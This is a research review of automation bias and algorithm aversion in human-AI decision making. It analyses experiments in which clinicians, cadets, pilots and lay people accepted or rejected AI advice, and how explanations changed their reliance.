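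In the experiment, 628 participants answered five questions without AI, then 14 with one type of support (or none), then five more without AI. The AI's suggestion was right on 10 of the 14. The table shows scores on the final five questions, adjusted for scores on the first five, and how often participants gave the AI's answer when it was wrong.

| Support | Right answers in the final test | Wrong advice followed |
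|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random answer | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% | 59% |

People who saw contrasts with the predicted answer learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations. Their accuracy while using the AI was about the same (56% against 58%), so they didn't have to make worse decisions to learn. However, the final test came straight after the task, and the improvement may not last.

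The evidence that predicting the misconception made the difference is weaker. Contrasts with a random exercise did almost as well, and the gap was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually met some of the person's needs. The online workers' original choices also varied widely, so a single average model must often have predicted the wrong answer for an individual. A model of each user might do better, but the researchers did not test one.

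Participants' feelings of competence were unrelated to how much they had learned, so developers can't use those feelings to judge whether an explanation has taught people anything.

The contrasts did not help people reject wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, participants with AI were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. These errors were particularly hard to catch because the researchers made them believable by having the AI suggest the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose. The contrastive explanation then compared it with their next most likely wrong choice, so both exercises on the screen were wrong. A contrast that included the right answer might have given people a better chance.

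### Whether a better mental model leads to better decisions

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) argues for improving users' mental models because a user and a system can perform better together when the user's mental model matches how the system behaves, and the user may also be better at finding the system's faults. It cites Bansal and colleagues' work on error boundaries as evidence for the improvement in joint performance.

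*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2018) tested whether simpler and more transparent models bring these benefits. The researchers varied the number of features a model used and whether people could see its internal workings. They measured how well people could predict the model's output, how closely they followed it and whether they noticed the model's mistakes.

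People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output. But according to Kaur and colleagues' summary, neither transparency nor the number of features affected how willing people were to follow the model. Too much transparency could even overload people with information and lead them to follow the model when it was wrong.

Someone can predict a model's output perfectly and still miss its mistakes. For example, a model might estimate a hospital stay as two days, plus one day for each decade of age over 50, plus three days if the patient lives alone. A nurse who sees this formula can work out that it will give seven days for a 70-year-old who lives alone. That estimate is wrong if the patient is moving to a hospice tomorrow, but a nurse busy checking the sum may not think of that. A colleague who sees only "seven days" might compare it with what she knows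 about the patient and notice the problem.

These results are compatible with those of Bansal and colleagues, whose workers learned in which cases the AI failed. People in the experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw how the model calculated its answers, but had to work out for themselves when the calculation would fail. A note that the formula ignores planned transfers would probably be more useful to the nurse than the formula itself.

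## What automation bias is and how often it occurs

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output and to neglect or discount evidence against it. For example, a nurse may know that a patient is moving to a hospice tomorrow and still record the seven-day stay that a system predicts. A single slip like this could be carelessness, but a nurse who regularly lets the system's output outweigh what she knows, or could easily find out, has automation bias.

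A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, such as treating a patient for pneumonia because the system reports it, even though the chest X-ray is clear. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as overlooking a broken rib that the system left unmarked. The recent experiments described below test only commission errors.

### Cockpit experiments and attention

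The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, when airliners had computers that monitored the aircraft and advised the crew. In 1999, they and Mark Burdick published *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, which describes an experiment where students had to watch gauges and respond to certain readings in a simplified flight task. Some students also had a computer that prompted them and recommended actions. The gauges were always right, but the computer occasionally failed.

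Students who had the computer responded correctly to 59% of the events it did not prompt them about, while students who had only the gauges responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the computer made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

The participants were not pilots, but professional pilots made similar errors in a flight simulator. Some who shut down an engine after a false fire warning later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

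In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained these errors by people's limited attention. When a machine seems to be doing one job well, people turn to other jobs. They may stop looking at the machine's gauges, or look at them without taking in the readings. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts make these errors too, and that practice and instructions do not reliably prevent them.

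*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a later review that fits this attention-based account. People made more automation bias errors with a system that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, presumably because the steady system gave them less reason to keep watching. However, attention explains why people overlook evidence better than it explains why they discount it. A doctor can see that a film looks clear, think about it, and still decide that the computer must be right.

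### Complacency, anchoring and other related biases

Complacency means monitoring a system less closely than one should. It does no visible harm while the system is right, whereas automation bias shows in the decisions people make. Parasuraman and Manzey saw the two as overlapping results of the same attention problem.

Anchoring occurs when an initial piece of information, whatever its source or relevance, pulls a later judgement towards it. A doctor who would have put a patient's risk at 20% might say 30% after seeing an AI's estimate of 50%, but a colleague's note could have the same effect. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on an AI's output as one aspect of automation bias.

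Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits one's beliefs, tends to make people stick with their first answer, while automation bias can lead them to abandon it for an AI's. When an AI agrees with a doctor's mistaken suspicion, both biases would lead her to accept its advice, so researchers learn most from cases where she and the AI disagree.

High trust is not automation bias either, because a doctor who trusts an accurate system may still look at the film.

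Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure to automation bias. People reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement, even when they have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. They also point out that avoiding automation bias does not necessarily make people averse to algorithms, because someone can be good at both rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice.

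### Bias or sound deference

Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether X-rays show pneumonia. The doctor is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average, 100 X-rays divide as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 63 | 7 |
| Doctor wrong | 27 | 3 |

The doctor and the AI disagree on 34 films, and the AI is right on 27 of them (79%). If the doctor always follows the AI, she gains 27 correct diagnoses and loses 7. An observer who saw only one of those 7 films would see her abandon a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, but the error results from a sensible policy unless something about that film should have warned her.

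Now suppose the doctor can open an X-ray from five years ago with one click. It shows the same shadow, so the shadow is probably an old scar. If doctors find such a scar ten times as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right, the odds that the AI is right fall from 27:7 to 27:70, a probability of about 28%. A doctor who sees the earlier X-ray and still follows the AI is discounting strong evidence, and if she does this regularly, she has automation bias.

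The case is less clear if she doesn't open the old film. If she always looks at old films when working alone but stops once an AI has given an answer, the AI has made her less careful. If she never looks at them even when working alone, the AI did not cause this bad habit.

To tell automation bias from reasonable deference, researchers need to know what people would have answered without the advice, either by asking them before they see it or by using a comparison group. When the advice is wrong, participants need access to evidence against it that they can understand. Researchers also need to know how accurate the person and the AI are, because deferring to a much more accurate adviser is often reasonable.

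Advice from a human is a useful control when testing for automation bias. If people abandon right answers just as often when the adviser is a human with the same reputation, they may be too easily persuaded, but not because the advice comes from a machine.

### Pathologists under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues had pathology experts estimate tumour cell percentages, first alone and then with an AI. They also tested the effect of time pressure by giving the experts a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round.

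The researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure. Laboratories need at least this share of tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, and a sample with too few can produce a false negative result. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts switched from their own first answer to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and gave up a right answer in 38. On average, though, their estimates were closer to the true percentages when they had the AI.

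Rosbach and colleagues treat the rate of negative consultations, 7% (38 of 560 estimates), as the rate of automation bias. Time pressure did not change this rate, with 19 cases in 280 estimates both with and without it. The errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the true figure compared with 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, the researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

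They measured anchoring separately, with a statistical model of how the experts combined the two estimates. Leaving out a constant term, it was

final estimate = 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate.

The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. A related measure of reliance also rose significantly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate).

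A weight of 0.44 is not a bias in itself, because the average of two equally good, independent estimates is usually better than either. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, so these experts may have used the AI's estimates more sensibly than most people use advice. It is more worrying that they also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, although less strongly.

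The two measures overlap. If an expert first estimates 20% and the AI estimates 40%, the formula gives a final estimate of about 29%. If the true figure is below 25%, this counts as a negative consultation, even though the expert's final estimate is closer to her first one than to the AI's.

No group repeated the task without AI, and experts don't always give the same estimate twice. Some first estimates near 25% would probably have crossed the threshold anyway, so the AI may not have caused all 38 errors.

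### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to look at pictures of aircraft and decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets had a guide to three visible features: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. After giving a first answer, they usually received a right or wrong recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

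The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covered only trials in which the AI gave wrong advice on the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice against the guide. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, views on AI and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

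This is a large difference, but we can't tell whether West Point's training caused it. The cadets had chosen a military career, and they took part three years later, when AI tools were more common. They were also better at the task, with 77% of their practice answers correct. The public got 52% correct, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep a first answer, so some of the public's switches may have been reasonable. The adjustment for practice scores reduces this problem but may not remove it.

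Across all trials, people switched about as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI, which suggests that it mattered little whether the adviser was a machine. The difference was at most one percentage point in both groups and was not significant. The adviser's testing record influenced cadets much more. They switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. The public switched about as often in both cases. These comparisons combine right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether people accepted errors from the AI and the analyst equally often.

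Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups, far more often than automation bias. But the advice can have been correct in only about half of the trials, so a 45% rate would mean that people rejected correct advice nearly every time they received it. The count most likely includes people whose first answer already agreed with the correct advice and who had no reason to switch, so the 45% figure is not good evidence of aversion.

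### Checking figures in company reports

The largest of these experiments is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as evidence on automation bias. The researchers paid 2,784 Americans to check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves. They scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

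Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the rest only had to click "incorrect". The extra work made people less willing to reject figures, whether right or wrong, so the first group accepted more of the AI's errors but rejected fewer of its correct figures. The first group's overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but a fuller analysis found no difference in accuracy.

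Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with favourable views accepted more of the AI's errors and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

The sceptics' advantage probably depended on how often the AI was wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 10%. With errors in four of the seven tables, the sceptic is right 74% of the time and the enthusiast 73%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the sceptic would be right 79% of the time and the enthusiast 87%.

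Beck and colleagues also made the AI either right on all of the first three tables or wrong on all of them. This had no clear effect on how people treated the later figures, although earlier research had found that people turn against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference either, though it was worth only £0.75.

The study had no group without AI suggestions and didn't record participants' answers before they saw the suggestions, so it can't show how many of the accepted errors were due to the AI. Participants probably accepted some errors because they didn't understand the rules for the task, and they might have accepted those from any source. They caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that couldn't be recognised without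 understanding the rules.

### Rates and their denominators

The experiments' rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers counted different errors and divided them by different totals.

| Study | Errors counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Right first answers changed to wrong ones after wrong advice | All 560 assisted estimates | 7% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Switches to wrong AI advice | 516 easy trials with right or wrong AI advice | 3.9% |
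| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Switches to wrong AI advice | Easy trials with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | Switches to wrong AI advice | 1,592 easy trials with right or wrong AI advice | 9.0% |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | Switches to wrong AI advice | Easy trials with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% |
| Beck and colleagues | Wrong figures accepted | Wrong figures, by type of error | 18% to 69% |

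For both groups in the West Point comparison, the rate roughly doubles when the calculation excludes trials where the AI was right. Even the higher figures appear to include trials in which the person's first answer was wrong, so there was no right answer to give up. If people's first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, the cadets gave up about 11% of their right answers for wrong advice, and the public gave up about 35%. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

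Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies in which people accepted negative consultations in 6% to 11% of cases, similar to the 7% in their own study. But the rate depends on accuracy as well as bias. The doctor who sensibly followed the better AI also had a rate of 7%, without neglecting any evidence.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing people who get wrong advice with people who get none. Rosbach and colleagues cite a combined analysis of medical studies that made this comparison, in which wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who would be wrong on 20% of cases without advice would be wrong on about 25% with wrong advice.

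### What makes automation bias more likely

Effort can discourage people from checking advice or from acting on what they find. Beck and colleagues varied only the effort of acting, since everyone had the same table to check. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that the difficulty of checking an automated answer can also contribute to automation bias, even when people have only one task.

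The evidence on workload is mixed. Most research links automation bias to doing several tasks at once, as the attention account predicts. Time pressure made people rely on automation more in some studies and less in others. Under a countdown, the pathologists gave the AI more weight but did not make more negative consultations. The countdown may have been a poor imitation of hospital work, where pressure usually comes from a long list of cases.

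People with less skill tend to follow advice more. In the pathology experiment, which grouped experts into four bands of experience from under 5 years to over 15, reliance fell by 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale with each step up. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, but this result was borderline significant. Those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with the AI made them feel surer. In the West Point comparison, however, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers had accounted for the other differences.

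Experiments may exaggerate automation bias if their participants don't know or care about the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The other four all gave experts tasks that fitted their work. When studies of experts doing their own kind of work did find bias, the evidence was much weaker.

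The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus that failed, which is some evidence against this, although a larger payment might have worked. Experts and online workers also differ in knowledge, and the emissions errors show how much that can matter.

Favourable attitudes to AI are a plausible cause, but the evidence is correlational. Beck and colleagues could not assign people to like or dislike AI, and people with different attitudes may differ in other ways. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

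### Rejecting right advice

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) found that clinicians accepted too little AI advice in most of its studies, although much of the concern about such advice is that people will accept too much. The paper combined results from more than 300 medical professionals in six simulated settings: knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and three kinds of endoscopy. All six used the answer-first procedure. The AI was right about 80% of the time in the five settings for which the paper reports accuracy.

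When clinicians and the AI disagreed, the clinicians kept their own answer 72% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer about four to six times for every time they gave it up. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer nearly twice for every time they corrected it. These figures are approximate because the paper's text and table differ slightly. By Schemmer and colleagues' measures, relative self-reliance was a little over 80% and relative AI reliance was a little over a third.

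The clinicians therefore missed much of the benefit of the advice. Their accuracy improved by 3.5 percentage points according to the paper's results, but by 2 points according to its abstract.

The pattern varied between groups. The 12 radiologists who read knee scans kept their own answer in 87% of disagreements, and their accuracy rose by only one point, which was not significant. The seven orthopaedic specialists who read spinal X-rays followed the AI in 44% of disagreements and gained about nine points, although the AI was less accurate than they were on average. Each specialist read only 12 images, so the sample is small.

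Keeping a wrong answer can be reasonable, just as following wrong advice can be. If a doctor and an AI are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. Without further evidence, the doctor is just as accurate on average if she keeps her own answer. The AI was less accurate than the average clinician in two of the six settings, but following it more often would probably have helped in the other four.

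Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that people tend to stick to their first answer. If so, the procedure may also have increased the number of rejections. It would have made clinicians less likely to abandon a correct first answer as well, so it may hide some automation bias.

Cabitza and colleagues also report an "appropriate reliance" score of 28%. When a clinician and the AI agree on the right answer, the score counts this as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence rises, so agreement by a clinician who was already certain does not count. The score therefore does not mean that clinicians used the advice badly the other 72% of the time.

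*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, reports similar results from 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians were again strongly attached to their first answers on the MRI scans. The data seem to come largely from the same studies, so this is not independent confirmation. Rosbach and colleagues provide some separate support. They judged that their pathologists were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted a first estimate, whether or not the advice was right.

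Expertise may explain part of the difference from experiments with online workers. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite research suggesting that novices tend to over-rely on AI because they are worse at detecting its errors, while experts may under-rely on it.

How a system presents its advice can also push the same person towards either failure. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that people accepted more advice when the AI stated high confidence, even if the advice was wrong. When it stated low confidence, they were more likely to reject correct advice.

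## What explanations do to automation bias

Early experiments gave little support to the idea that explanations reduce automation bias. Many researchers had expected them to, because a doctor who can check the reasons for an AI's advice has a better chance of noticing when the advice is wrong.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) compared AI advice with and without explanations. According to *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), participants were more willing to accept advice that came with an explanation, but they were no more accurate. Accepting more advice, both right and wrong, raises *p* but lowers *q* in the team accuracy formula, so the two effects can cancel out.

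Two years later, Vered, Livni and colleagues tested explanations in a game called Coloured Trails and a simulated radiology task (*The effects of explanations on automation bias*). Explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, but they helped people finish faster and often made them more accurate.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues found much the same in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), when they asked 457 doctors and other clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. With advice from deliberately biased models, such as one that reported pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, accuracy fell to 61.7%. Adding heatmaps to explain the advice raised it only to 63.9%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.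 A heatmap can highlight an irrelevant part of an X-ray, but it can't show that the model is reacting to the patient's age.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues offered a reason for these disappointing results. They argued that people weigh whether checking the AI is worth the effort, and that an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it reduces that effort. In their tests with mazes, explanations helped when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to follow. They made little difference on easy mazes, which people could check quickly without help.

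We can write the idea as a simple rule. Checking is worthwhile if

c < e × d × L,

where *c* is the cost of checking, *e* is how often the user thinks the AI is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check catches an error, and *L* is the loss from an error that slips through.

Suppose an AI reads the totals from invoices and gets 10% of them wrong. Each missed error takes a clerk 20 minutes to sort out later, and adding up the invoice catches nine errors in ten. A check therefore saves an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8 minutes of later work. If adding up an invoice takes four minutes, the clerk saves time by accepting the AI's total. If the AI also marks where it found the total, and looking there takes 20 seconds and catches as many errors, checking saves time. If the AI instead gives an explanation that takes three minutes to understand, the clerk still saves time by accepting the total.

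But an explanation that makes checking easier could also make it seem unnecessary, by changing how often the clerk expects the AI to be wrong. If a confident paragraph persuades her that the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, she would expect a check to save just 0.01 × 0.9 × 20 = 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. Even the 20-second check would then seem to take more time than it saves.

Vered and colleagues found shorter completion times, which could mean that people checked more efficiently or that they checked less.

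### Lay people and language-model text

Most early explanations were heatmaps, feature weights or short notes, but language models can now write fluent paragraphs. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared these with older kinds of explanation.

In the first of two experiments, 623 people with no medical background judged whether photographs showed melanoma or an ordinary mole. Each saw 12 photographs, half of light skin and half of dark skin. The AI was right on exactly 10 of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays:

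- the AI's prediction and its confidence;
- the prediction with a heatmap;
- the prediction with similar photographs that had the same diagnosis;
- the prediction with a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

They also varied whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's suggestion.

Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change for each display, in percentage points.

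| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. When the journal published the study, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, quoted him giving the same two figures, rounded to 13% and 21%.

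Compared with showing the prediction alone, every display increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. So the explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more without helping them tell when to follow it. This still raised their accuracy because the AI was better at the task than they were. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 83.3%.

The text explanations were persuasive even when they were poor. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how much they would help with a diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated low, text improved accuracy by about 12 points more than heatmaps and 9 points more than similar photographs. When the AI was wrong, text also made people's confidence a less reliable sign of their accuracy.

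GPT-4V rarely invented a sign that wasn't in the photograph. More often, it cited a real sign of melanoma that was only partly present or hard to judge. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. A reader could confirm this, but harmless moles can also be lopsided, so confirming it gave the reader a reason to believe the wrong answer.

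Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have made GPT-4V sound more confident. More tentative text might have done less harm.

### When persuasive text pays off

Whether lay people are better off with written explanations depends on how often the AI is right. Let *a* be its accuracy. Compared with the bare prediction, the text added 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost an extra 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it was wrong. The text therefore wins on average if

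4.8a > 6.5(1 − a),

which is true when *a* is above 6.5/11.3, or about 58%. At the AI's actual accuracy of 83.3%, the text was ahead by about three points.

But someone choosing a system first has to decide whether to use it at all. By the same method, people do better with AI advice and written explanations than with no AI only if the AI is right more than 61% of the time. For the prediction alone, the threshold is 63%. If the AI were right 60% of the time, people would do slightly better with written explanations than with the prediction alone, but best with no AI.

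These thresholds are rough. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated the text's extra harm at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. Even if the extra benefit is exactly 4.8 points, the 58% threshold could be anywhere from 6% to 66%. The four displays did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

The calculation also assumes that the effects stay constant. People who used an AI that was wrong 40% of the time might learn to distrust it, especially if they found out which answers were wrong. The calculation also counts every error equally, although missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Most of the improvement came from the moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Since half the photographs showed each condition, detection of melanoma must have improved by only about one point.

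### Whether physicians resisted wrong advice

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years' experience, entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The researchers focused on four conditions, including eczema and Lyme disease, but also included others. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors. Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that "clinicians caught AI errors".

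The figures don't establish this, because without AI the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If they were about as accurate on the cases the AI got wrong, abandoning every right answer would have lowered their accuracy on those cases by only 11.5 points. The lay people started near 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

Physicians also had very few chances to make this mistake. Only those who answered before seeing the AI could give up an independent first answer. If they were half of the 153 and each saw about 2.5 wrong suggestions, they faced about 190 wrong suggestions. At a rate of 11.5%, they would have started with a right answer in about 22 of these cases, or five or six for each display. Lay people shown the written explanations lost the equivalent of about 30% of their right answers. The same loss among physicians would be about two cases for each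 display.

Accuracy also can't show how many physicians replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, because these physicians scored zero both times. Physicians who stuck to their own wrong diagnosis did not catch the AI's error in any useful sense either.

The physicians may have been slow to accept any advice. With the AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time. Even if the AI was also right in all of those cases, they put its diagnosis first in at most about 42% of the cases it got right. About 60% of their lists of three included the right diagnosis, so many physicians seem to have added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first.

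Xu and colleagues found better evidence for the value of expertise by giving the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They also report that more of the students were "deferential", meaning they were wrong on every case the AI got wrong. This measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. A physician with an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would get two such cases wrong 78% of the time (0.885²) even without the AI. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw the AI.

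Written explanations improved physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, less than the 25.8 points from the AI's prediction alone, but the difference was not significant. However, physicians who saw the text were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong, and this held even when the AI was wrong. They may have read the text more critically than lay people did.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

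Half the participants in each experiment saw the AI's suggestion before they answered. They then reconsidered each case with the suggestion hidden, so everyone answered twice. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, but neither difference was significant.

More people tended to be deferential when they saw the AI's output first. Among lay people, the share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but this was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The largest rise among physicians was 19 points, for those who saw written explanations. Each of the eight combinations of display and order had about 19 physicians, so this is a difference of about four people.

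Xu and colleagues call these results "clear evidence" for having people answer first. That seems too strong, given the small groups, the flawed measure of deference and the lack of any difference in final accuracy. Asking for an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, and other experiments have tested it more directly.

### Short answers, lists and step-by-step reasoning

The form of a written explanation may matter as much as its fluency. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three forms with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The other groups saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes uncorrected, in one of three forms: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses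 with a comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| GPT-4's output | First diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column cover cases where GPT-4's reasons were correct but its diagnosis was wrong, and cases where both were wrong. The step-by-step format had only cases where both were wrong.

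Radiologists did significantly better with step-by-step reasoning than with a short answer or a list of five options. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped the radiologists notice GPT-4's errors. But they followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the short answer, and far more often with the list. The researchers suggest that five named options can look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others.

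Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 cases could raise radiologists' accuracy by up to five points, even if they never read the reasoning. The researchers therefore adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the step-by-step group still did best. But when they kept only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, the advantage disappeared. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer.

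Spitzer and colleagues point out that these remaining cases gave the explanations less chance to help. This is plausible because radiologists without AI already got 77.6% of them right. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence for asking a language model to reason step by step than for showing doctors the reasoning. Giving two groups the same diagnoses, but showing only one group the reasoning steps, would separate the two effects.

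### Heatmaps on mammograms

A small study from Milan found a much larger reduction in automation bias. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, a radiology trade press report, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, first alone, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice and heatmaps. The rounds were at least a month apart. The AI rated how suspicious each mammogram was, and the researchers secretly changed 30% of its ratings by one category.

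When the altered advice appeared before the radiologists gave their own rating, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When they had already given a rating, wrong revisions towards the AI's advice fell from 33.9% without heatmaps to 17.2% with them. Less experienced radiologists made more of these errors but improved more with heatmaps.

Practice could explain some or all of this, as it could in the dermatologists' eye-tracking experiment. The heatmaps came last, so the radiologists had already seen every mammogram twice and had completed a round with an AI that gave altered advice in 30% of cases. A month's gap makes it harder to remember particular images, but the radiologists may still have remembered that the AI was often slightly wrong.

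The altered ratings may also have been easier to catch than real errors. If the researchers changed a rating but not its heatmap, the two might not match. For example, a radiologist might see a worrying rating beside a heatmap with no clear focus. When a model makes a real error, the rating and heatmap come from the same faulty calculation, so they may look entirely consistent.

Pesapane and colleagues present the study as a controlled demonstration, not an estimate of how often radiologists make these errors in routine screening, where the AI would be wrong far less often.

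### Trust and responsibility

Explanations may also have opposing effects. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, tested this in 2026 with 200 people who judged whether used cars cost more or less than $15,000. Each person judged 12 cars and could change each answer after seeing an AI's. About half also saw a SHAP chart of the features behind the AI's answer. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 50%.

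Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how far they held it responsible for the outcome. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how these ratings related to negative consultations, in which people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In the table, a positive number means more of these errors.

| Link between perceived transparency and negative consultations | Strength |
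|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | 0.664 × 0.327 = +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer of these errors. But people who found it more transparent also tended to think it was competent and to hold it responsible. Both attitudes were associated with more errors, enough that people who found the AI more transparent tended to make more errors overall.

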